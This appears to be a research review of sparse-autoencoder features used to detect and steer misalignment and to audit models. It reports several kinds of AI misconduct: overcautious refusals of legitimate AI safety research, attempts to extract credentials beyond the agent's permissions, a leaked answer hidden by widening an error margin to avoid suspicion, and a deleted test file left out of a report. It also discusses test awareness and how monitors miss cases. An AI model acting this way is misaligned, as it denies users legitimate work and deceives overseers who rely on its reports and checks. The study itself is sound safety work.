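The rise in feature #10's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the normal ones. For the most relevant features, average activity on just one of the 44 prompts was enough to classify a model accurately. But Wang and colleagues had found the feature using a ranking based on nine of the same misaligned models, so this was not an out-of-distribution test.

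Models that weren't used in the ranking are more informative. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, feature #10 became substantially more active with only 5% bad data. Misalignment on the 44 prompts appeared only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive in other tests.

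The feature gave no such signal for another group of models, trained on answers and code written by people. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but #10 was not very active in them. The misaligned answers mostly appeared alongside incoherent ones, and fell below 1% when Wang and colleagues excluded the less coherent models. They think this is a separate effect. If so, a monitor that tracked only #10 would miss it.

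An auditor may not have prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only samples of the fine-tuning data. Feature #10 came 58th. The three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100, so someone reading the labels could have found all four. They would still have had to test the features' effects to decide which ones to worry about.

### A quick repair and its limits

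Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse on the standard test. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment was down to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. Correct health advice brought it down to 0.5% in the same number of steps. (That makes 140 examples, although the paper prints 120.)

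Some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. In the model repaired with health advice, feature #10 also stayed above its original level, which suggests the repair was incomplete.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious limit in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could pass the usual test but still gave misaligned answers when asked to format their replies as Python strings, which resemble the insecure code training data.

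Mixing ordinary chat with the insecure code also left misalignment that the usual test mostly missed. GPT-4o versions trained on such mixtures, with up to 90% insecure code, gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in that test. With the Python format, a version trained on only 20% insecure code did so 22.3% of the time.

This suggests that #10's early rise, at 5% bad data, may instead have been a response to misalignment that the 44 prompts could not bring out. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment at 5% insecure code when they used the Python format. But they did not measure SAE features, and their mixtures contained chat, whereas Wang and colleagues used secure code.

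### The assistant feature

Bad training might strengthen a harmful character, weaken a helpful one, or do both. OpenAI's December 2025 blog post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the same kind of search among the 1,000 features whose activity *fell* most.

Feature #-1, which fell furthest, was also the best at repairing misaligned models. Turning it up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every one of them. Steering with any other repairing feature made the models less coherent.

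OpenAI calls this feature the "assistant persona" feature. On web pages, it fires on instructional writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. In chats, it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is the most active feature. Several of the other repairing features fire on practical advice or on the answers in question-and-answer text.

Many of the best repairing features did little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when turned down. Turning down #-1 made its answers whimsical and abstract. Lower activation of these features therefore probably doesn't cause emergent misalignment by itself, and OpenAI describes them as protective. But turning one up pushes the model strongly at every token, and may override the bad character without undoing what training changed.

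Claude 3 Sonnet has a comparable feature for AI assistants, 1M/80091. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it at −2 times its maximum, Sonnet called itself a person. Much like GPT-4o's whimsy, this was a change of character without obvious malice. The comparison is loose because the SAEs and steering methods differ, and Templeton and colleagues did not test the feature on a model damaged by bad fine-tuning.

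### Features that cause a bad answer

Ranking features by how much they change requires a version of the model from before the problem began, and a feature can change a great deal without affecting the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tried to avoid both problems by using attribution.

They took a model trained on wrong health information and collected 35 pairs of replies, one misaligned and one acceptable, to the same prompts. For each reply, they estimated how much each feature's direction had contributed:

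$$A_i = -\left(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\right)\left((\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\right)$$

Here **x** is the activation vector at a token of the prompt, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over many prompts, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, and **g** is the gradient of the loss. The loss is high when the model assigns the reply a low probability. A large positive score means that the activation is unusually far along the feature's direction and that this makes the reply more likely. They averaged the scores over each prompt, subtracted the acceptable reply's score from the misaligned one's, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

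Templeton and colleagues used attribution to compare two possible next words, but this version scores a whole reply. It also doesn't use the SAE's encoder, so a direction can score highly even where its feature is inactive.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with features from two lists, one chosen by attribution and the other containing 100 features chosen by change in activity. More of the attribution features could raise or lower misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Attribution also did better when they repeated the test, using 148 pairs of replies, on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

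The same feature had the largest effect in both tests, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. It activates most strongly on long political arguments, and increasing its activation makes the model aggressive and inflammatory, hence the name "provocative" feature.

The link between the two problems is surprising because endorsing someone's beliefs seems closer to flattery than to outrage. The feature may make replies more extreme, whether hostile or approving.

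It is unclear how much the new list overlaps with the ten features from June. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report whether it includes the toxic persona feature. They number features by attribution, so their #10 is a different feature. None of the June labels describes political argument, so the first search may have missed a strong feature, or the ranking may depend on the model and prompts.

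### Replications in open-weight models

Arditi and Chen began a similar search before they learned of OpenAI's work, and reported it in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice and looked for features whose directions matched the change in average activations. Each of their SAEs had 131,072 features.

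Llama has an "evil persona" feature, 87027, which activates on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character with no safeguards. Qwen has features for fictional villains (89766), cruelty (129593) and sarcasm (94077). Removing ten chosen features from one layer of each model reduced misalignment significantly but did not eliminate it. However, Llama's ten features also became considerably more active in a model trained on *good* data, which complicates the link between these features and misalignment.

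In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used a better comparison: one version of each model trained on harmful advice and another trained on good advice in the same field. This cancels out changes that come merely from learning about medicine or law. They chose about 30 features per model, partly by their labels, and used them to steer the versions trained on good advice.

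| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

(The last column uses the full results for each kind of training data. The paper's summary gives lower figures for Llama and Qwen.)

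Only about one feature in five worked. In the three smaller models, however, steering with the selected features gave average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for features drawn at random from those that had changed most. It is therefore unlikely that just any strong steering would have had the same effect.

Vetter and colleagues also confirmed that strengthening weakened assistant features can reduce misalignment. Turning up a Llama feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%.

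Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used features to prevent the problem during training. They found 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment, then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}(f_i - f_i^{\text{orig}})^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}(f_i^{\text{orig}} - f_i)^2\right]$$

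$K^+$ contains the features that bad training strengthens, and $K^-$ contains those it weakens. $f_i^{\text{orig}}$ is a feature's activity in the original model. The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction. Although the features came from a model trained on bad financial advice, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data, though slightly less well.

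The misalignment gradually came back with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then found more features in the same layer that could steer the model, and blocking those as well kept misalignment lower. The original 20 features were evidently important to the bad behaviour, but it could also arise in other ways.

### Does the bad character come from human writing?

If these characters come from pretraining, fine-tuning on text written by people might be enough to bring them out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated their features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of this text mostly made the models incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini based on the documents produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4%, and the models stayed largely coherent.

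In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reported emergent misalignment in models trained on chemistry answers that people had posted online. Two months later, Vetter and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, only synthetic data or reinforcement learning had previously produced it. In the chemistry experiments, the most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most upvoted ones, but both caused misalignment. The persona account does not easily explain the effect of the upvoted answers, since there is no obvious reason why a good chemistry answer should suggest a malicious author. Fine-tuning may also weaken a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

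### One character or several?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They measured how close each of 822 prompts was to the bad training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to closer prompts, and the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relationship is probably looser for single prompts.

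They then compared four fine-tuned models with the original models instructed to be evil, this time on a wider set of prompts. The correlation averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 with the instruction. A model that had switched completely to an evil character should have behaved more like the instructed one.

This is good evidence against a complete switch, but persona features could still be involved. Fine-tuning could strengthen a villainous character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, which would also fit the Python-format results. Li and colleagues did not measure whether features like #10 are more active on prompts closer to the training data.

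Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the character also depends on the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one. However, the legal model gave a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts on 92% of the test questions, so an auditor could not rely on such a model's description of itself.

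Fine-tuning on insecure code may also damage a model's ability to play characters at all. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different people. The original model chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, but it also rose to 48% after training on secure code. Answers also became less repeatable in all four model families tested. Repeatability fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of that loss seems to come from fine-tuning itself.

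## Features used to audit models before release

An auditor has to examine a model without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a practice case at Anthropic by training a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide this aim. Reward models score a chatbot's replies during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models had flaws, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws. It then also exploited flaws it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

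Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find it. The successful teams used SAE features, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the training data.

A follow-up study found that semantic search of the training data, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, also worked well. The game therefore shows that SAE features can help auditors find a hidden objective, but not that auditors need them. The game also suited text search unusually well, because the objective came from documents that described it. A fault that arises by accident, for instance from poorly designed rewards, may leave no such description in the training data.

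### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. During training, the model remarked more and more often that it was being tested. It rarely misbehaved when it made such remarks, which raised the worry that it might behave worse when it believed a situation was real. It might also be recognising tests without mentioning them.

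Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then used model diffing, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o, to find the features whose average activity rose most between an early snapshot and the final model. Four of them stood out on tests of misbehaviour:

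| Feature | What it responds to or promotes |
|---|---|
| 462980, fake or suspicious content | False statements and invented terms; makes words like "fraud" more likely |
| 1016802, fictional content | Makes the word "fictional" more likely |
| 528235, machine-generated text | Boilerplate and nonsense; makes "lorem", from a standard placeholder text, more likely |
| 909609, rationalism and AI safety | Discussions of AI safety, and websites such as LessWrong |

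The feature for fake content rose more than any other on two of the tests. One used "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. On that test, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the feature could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

The top-ten lists also included features for fragments of words, C# code and colons in data files, so someone had to decide which entries mattered. An automatic system wrote most of the labels, but people rewrote the labels of all four features in the table.

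To see whether test awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from these four features and six related ones, one at a time. It did the same with four contrastive vectors, one of which was the difference between the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80 of 100 honeypots and misbehaved in none. Steering with each of the directions made such remarks less common. Some directions also caused misbehaviour, in at most eight or nine of the 100 honeypots. Steering with ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not just a result of disturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 honeypots without steering.

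The effect of steering depended heavily on the test. Steering produced one or a few cases of misbehaviour on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and none on a test about financial crime. The effect could be much larger in longer simulated conversations. Sonnet 4.5 normally recognised a scenario about a polluting mine as a test and declined to take part. With the fake-content feature turned down, it kept production going while villagers downstream fell ill with arsenic poisoning, and described the harm as a manageable trade-off.

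Anthropic also tested whether the four features predicted misbehavior in 1,000 unsteered replies from the earlier snapshot. They did so only slightly better than chance, and the company concluded that they explain a small part of the natural variation. It also could not rule out that its directions mixed test awareness with something closer to ethics, in which case steering would have weakened both.

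Neel Nanda, who took part in DeepMind's harmful-intent test, has argued that simple steering vectors were decisive in this audit. Anthropic's results largely support this. In the simulated conversations, both the vector from two short sentences about fiction and reality and the fake-content feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour. For its next models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used contrastive vectors rather than SAE features to steer test awareness.

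The SAE helped with discovery, since it put fake content at the top of a list without anyone specifying that concept. Even for discovery, its value is hard to measure because the model's own remarks had already pointed to the same problem.

### Explaining odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a more routine use of features. Researchers again trained the SAE on a post-training snapshot, this time using activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. When they noticed a strange reply, they looked at which features were active and then checked their interpretation with other methods.

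One of these was an *activation oracle*, a copy of the model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to describe activations in words. Another was an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the model's output.

In one case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem. The right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, which suggested that the model might be lying. But the attribution graph indicated that Opus had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result overrode the tool's output.

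Features for deception fired just after the model wrote 491, and the oracle's descriptions also mentioned deception. Anthropic concluded that Opus had not set out to mislead anyone but recognised afterwards that its statement was misleading. An auditor who had read only the labels would probably have reached a harsher conclusion. The label was reasonable, but the feature's activity did not explain why the model gave the answer.

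Features also helped explain why Opus 4.6 refused some harmless requests for help with AI safety research. It refused 14% of them in Anthropic's test, compared with around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. In one case, a user wanted to make test prompts more realistic so that a model would not recognise them as tests. Opus declined on the grounds that this would undermine safety testing, although the user's purpose was to improve it.

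Anthropic suspected that this odd excuse was a cover story. But features for harmful requests and deceptive acts had fired on the user's message, before Opus began to reply, which suggests that it sincerely misjudged the request. Researchers also looked for features related to concealment or false excuses where Opus gave its reasons, and found only ones that were already active on the prompt. This second finding is weaker evidence, because such features could be missing even if the excuse was false, unless the SAE has a feature that fires reliably when a model makes a false excuse.

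A feature for panic and anxiety fired when Opus got stuck between two answers, usually on a problem where training had rewarded the wrong one. On a geometry problem, Opus repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but kept writing 48, and eventually blamed a demon. The feature fired for relevant reasons in about 0.5% of the training episodes, including many long chains of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. It may have detected something the text did not show, or it may track difficult problems. Anthropic did not report a test that would distinguish these explanations.

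### Scanning training transcripts

Each of these investigations began with a transcript that had already attracted attention. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, it produces far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic therefore began to use features to choose which ones to examine. For Opus 4.6 it monitored a fraction of the transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, describes the first use of the method on a large scale. It works as follows:

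1. Researchers list concepts in advance, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, deception, test awareness and distress.
2. An automatic system writes pairs of texts with and without each concept, and finds features that distinguish them. Researchers add other features that they noticed while reading particular transcripts.
3. The system samples new training transcripts from time to time and records each feature's highest activation in each one.
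4. It flags a transcript if that value is in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
5. A Claude model groups the flagged transcripts and removes groups where the feature fired for a dull reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction.
6. The system filters the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst.

Taking the highest activation is the same max-pooling that Bricken and colleagues used on prompts about biology. One suspicious moment in a long session can therefore raise an alarm, but longer transcripts are also more likely to cross the threshold by chance.

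The top-1% rule flags many ordinary transcripts. If a scan used 50 features that fired independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would cross at least one threshold, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.395. Real features overlap, so the share would be lower, but the later filtering still has to remove many false alarms.

Anthropic gives three examples of what the scan of Mythos Preview found:

| What the model did | Label of the feature that fired |
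|---|---|
| Searched the file system for the criteria used to score its task, and found them | Strategic manipulation |
| Opened an application finder to run commands that its own tools did not allow | Snooping and stealthy investigation; security bypass |
| Emptied some files because a bug had left it without a tool to delete them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |

The first two are clearly useful to know about. The third is less clear, since emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. Anthropic worried that rewarding an act the model represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions in general, much as training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. This worry depends on taking the word "guilt" fairly literally, but the feature might instead respond to any workaround that the instructions seem to discourage.

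The company sometimes corrected training problems that the scan found, but it never used the features' activity directly as a reward or penalty. A model trained to keep a "deception" feature inactive might learn to deceive in ways that the feature does not detect.

The examples show that the scan can find real problems. Anthropic did not publish the share of alarms that were justified, or any estimate of how many bad episodes the scan missed. It also did not compare the scan with the obvious alternative, having a language model read the same transcripts.

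### Reckless actions in Mythos Preview

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took alarming steps to finish a task. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. After the user insisted that it had signed changes before, the model searched the system for access tokens, then tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

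A feature for unsafe and risky code fired occasionally, most strongly when the model proposed reading the memory directly. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were also active. Anthropic concluded that the model recognised the risk, though neither the features nor the written descriptions of its activations gave clear evidence that it thought the act was wrong.

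In another session, the model was not supposed to see certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad and found the answer by accident. It then submitted that number and deliberately widened the margin of error around it to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Features for cheating and for having privileged information fired once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired as the model chose the margin.

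This case is more convincing than most because the features were inactive before the leak, even though the whole session was about databases. That earlier period serves as a small control for the topic. However, much of the later evidence was also visible without the features. The model had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which would have made any attentive reader suspicious.

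Anthropic saw cover-ups of this kind in only a few transcripts, all from earlier versions of the model.

### When turning up a dangerous feature makes a model safer

Clamping the insecure-code feature to a high value made Claude 3 Sonnet write a buffer overflow. Anthropic got a very different result with the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Mythos Preview when it restarted the session about missing credentials many times and used the feature to steer the model in both directions.

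Turning the feature down stopped the model from considering a search for credentials, so it did the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also made the search less common, because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other scenarios, turning the feature up moderately made the bad action more common, while turning it up further led to refusals.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both a risky action and disapproval of it, so that weak steering brings the action to mind and strong steering triggers the disapproval. Some support comes from emotion vectors, which are contrastive directions computed from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. The ten emotion vectors closest to the feature's direction all represented unpleasant, agitated states such as disgust and rage. But the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so this is weak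 evidence of what the feature mostly represents.

These results complicate plans to make a model safer by turning down a dangerous-sounding feature, or to judge a feature by steering at only one strength. They also make changes during training harder to interpret. Anthropic found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activity shifted over post-training and the effect of steering with it, and a feature's effects could also change during training.

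The company had more success searching the training data. Researchers looked for phrases and commands typical of a bad behaviour and could sometimes find the examples that had reinforced it. As in the auditing game, a simple text search was competitive with a much more elaborate analysis of the model.

### Objections to the audits

One objection is that investigators read the feature labels after they know what happened. If the dictionary is large, someone who studies a transcript of a model stealing credentials will probably find some active feature with a sinister label. A feature for security risks would presumably also fire when an engineer inspects the same files with permission. To show that the features track wrongdoing, Anthropic would need to report how often they fire in legitimate sessions with similar commands.

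The scan partly avoids this problem because researchers choose most of its concepts before seeing the transcripts. Anthropic also compared destructive actions with harmless continuations of similar sessions, but it reported that comparison for emotion and persona vectors, not for the SAE features in its case studies. As another safeguard, it looks for agreement with written descriptions of the activations, which it says now come from an "activation verbalizer" instead of an oracle. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain invented details.

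The two methods sometimes give conflicting results. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permissions setting to a script, the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for policy violations, evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote the plan, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic proposes that the features detected the evasion of a check but did not indicate that the model considered evasion wrong. This is plausible, but such a flexible explanation could fit almost any pair of results.

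Outsiders also cannot check the features. The system cards show labels, sample passages and the words a feature promotes, but the models' weights and the SAEs are private. The independent tests in the Opus 4.6 card examined behaviour. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment because the model said so often that it was being tested. According to Anthropic, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Test awareness therefore makes internal evidence more valuable, but only the developer can collect it.

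The most serious safety concern is that monitoring will miss something. In one training episode, Mythos Preview was instructed not to modify any test files. Its changes broke a test that had been passing, so it deleted the test file and did not mention this in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about being graded. SAE features for knowingly breaking rules fired, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader, so a scan based only on features could not have flagged that concept. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature.

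Signals based on emotion could fail in a more misleading way. The scan included distress, but when Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered sessions, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activity of the positive vectors, so a monitor that treated calm as a sign of safety would have rated the risk lowest just before some of the worst behaviour.

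Reading what a model writes may also become a less reliable backup. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

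## How feature labels and steering results fare under stricter tests

Anthropic's auditors usually had a label for a feature, written from text on which the feature fires, and sometimes they also knew what happened when they steered with it, turning it up or down. Nearly all the evidence about features for bugs, flattery, danger and refusal consists of labels and steering results like these. Both can mislead, whatever the feature's subject, and researchers have since tested both more strictly, mostly on open models.

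### Labels and weak activations

To measure specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus compare a feature's label with the passages that activated it. The rubric had four scores:

| Score | How the label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | It has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or relates to a distant part of the passage |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating words, or relates to text near them |
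| 3 | It cleanly identifies the activating words |

Features matched their labels less well when they activated weakly. The transit feature, for example, fires strongly on trains, ferries and even wormholes, but also fires weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to use.

Several explanations are possible. The model may represent the concept as less likely to be present, or the text may be about a related idea. The SAE may have separated its features badly, or overlapping directions may interfere with one another. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only on less typical text.

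Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations being less specific, because the largest activations influence the model's behavior most. They had also seen that rounding very weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

Focusing on strong activations is reasonable when the aim is to explain an output, but a monitor may still need the weak ones, as the feature for AI that threatens humanity showed.

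### Features that stay silent

A feature with high specificity can still miss many of the cases it is meant to detect. If 190 of 10,000 messages are harmful requests, and a feature fires on 95 of them and on 5 other messages, then 95% of the messages it fires on are harmful requests. But it misses half of all the harmful requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to measure sensitivity at scale by leaving the label out:

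1. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature, mostly the ones that activate it most strongly.
2. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages of the same kind, without showing it a label.
3. They ran the new passages through the original model and counted how many activated the feature.

They applied this to a public dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but a good label was only a weak guide to sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features whose automatic labels had scored at least 0.9 for accuracy, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

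Passages might have failed to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote them badly, so people compared some of them with real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature.

Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size among smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. This is awkward for safety work because finding rare concepts requires larger dictionaries.

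The averages are also probably too high for the features auditors care about. To be included, a feature had to activate at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, or about once in 130,000. Sonnet's largest dictionary could have a feature for something that appears only once in 12 million tokens. Tian and colleagues also dropped features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, the two filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. They were most likely to remove features that depend on a long stretch of conversation, as a feature for deception or sycophancy may well do.

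The test measures sensitivity only to text like the feature's own examples, not to everything its label covers. In early trials, adding the automatic label to GPT-4.1-mini's prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some labels were too general. Relying on a label alone will therefore probably lead to more misses than these averages suggest.

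### Splitting and absorption

Two known faults of SAEs help to explain the misses. One is feature splitting, as when Sonnet's single "San Francisco" feature became eleven in the largest dictionary. If someone labelled just one of the eleven "San Francisco", much of the text about the city would not activate it. The remedy is to find the other ten, which is possible because their directions are close together.

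Absorption is harder to notice. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a "math" feature does not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents mathematics along a direction **m**, and whatever is special about algebra along **a**. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. On a passage about algebra, the activation vector is

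$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}$$

To reconstruct **m** + **a**, an SAE with one feature for **m** and one for **a** must activate both at 1, so its L1 penalty is 2λ. Another SAE could have an "algebra" feature that points along **m** + **a** and reconstruct the vector from that feature alone, with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Algebra is always mathematics, so the second SAE loses no accuracy, and training favours it. Its "math" feature then learns to stay at zero whenever **a** is present. In a TopK SAE, using one feature instead of two frees one of the K places.

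*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the usual measure of absorption using a feature for words that start with S. If the feature fires on seven of ten such words and other features cover the other three, its sensitivity is 70% and the absorption score is 30%. The paper infers from published benchmark results that absorption is worse in SAEs that allow fewer features to be active at once. This agrees with Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features per token.

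Absorption is a problem for safety monitors because it makes them miss cases systematically. A general feature for dangerous requests could fail to activate on subjects, such as bombs or drugs, that are common enough to have their own features. Testing it on a few unusual requests would not reveal these failures.

Features can also stop firing when concepts appear together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports experiments that combined pairs of known features in synthetic data. The combinations rarely activated anything unexpected in the SAE, but some SAE features that fired on one member of a pair alone did not fire when both were present. The effect was mild and was clearest when the data contained only ten true features. It still suggests testing a feature on mixed text, such as a flattering review of a buggy program, as well as on examples of a single concept.

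### Invented data with known answers

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so nobody can directly check how many of them an SAE has found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made up data for which they did have such a list. Each data point was a vector with 100 dimensions:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

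The 3,200 true features $\mathbf{f}_i$ are random directions of length 1. The switch $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features are active at once.

This kind of data matches the assumptions behind SAEs. The researchers also gave each SAE the right settings, with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active features. They tested four designs, including TopK and JumpReLU, which were introduced earlier. The other two were BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of data instead of at each point, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn their features in a hierarchy.

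They measured how well each SAE rebuilt the data by its explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert_2^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average vector. The test for whether an SAE had found a true feature used the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity to that feature. The table shows the share of true features that each design recovered.

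| Design | All features equally common | Some features far more common than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, the three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK found nearly all of them, so the data contained enough information to do so. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK allowed fewer false solutions because it fixes the number of active features at every data point.

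The second column uses feature frequencies closer to those in real text, with the most common features up to about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can score well on reconstruction while missing nearly all the rarer ones.

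Sonnet's dictionaries showed a similar pattern, with features for common chemical elements but not for rare ones. The experiments on synthetic data also showed that a dictionary can have such gaps even when its reconstruction is good. Sonnet's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, but that figure alone is little evidence of how many of Sonnet's concepts they found.

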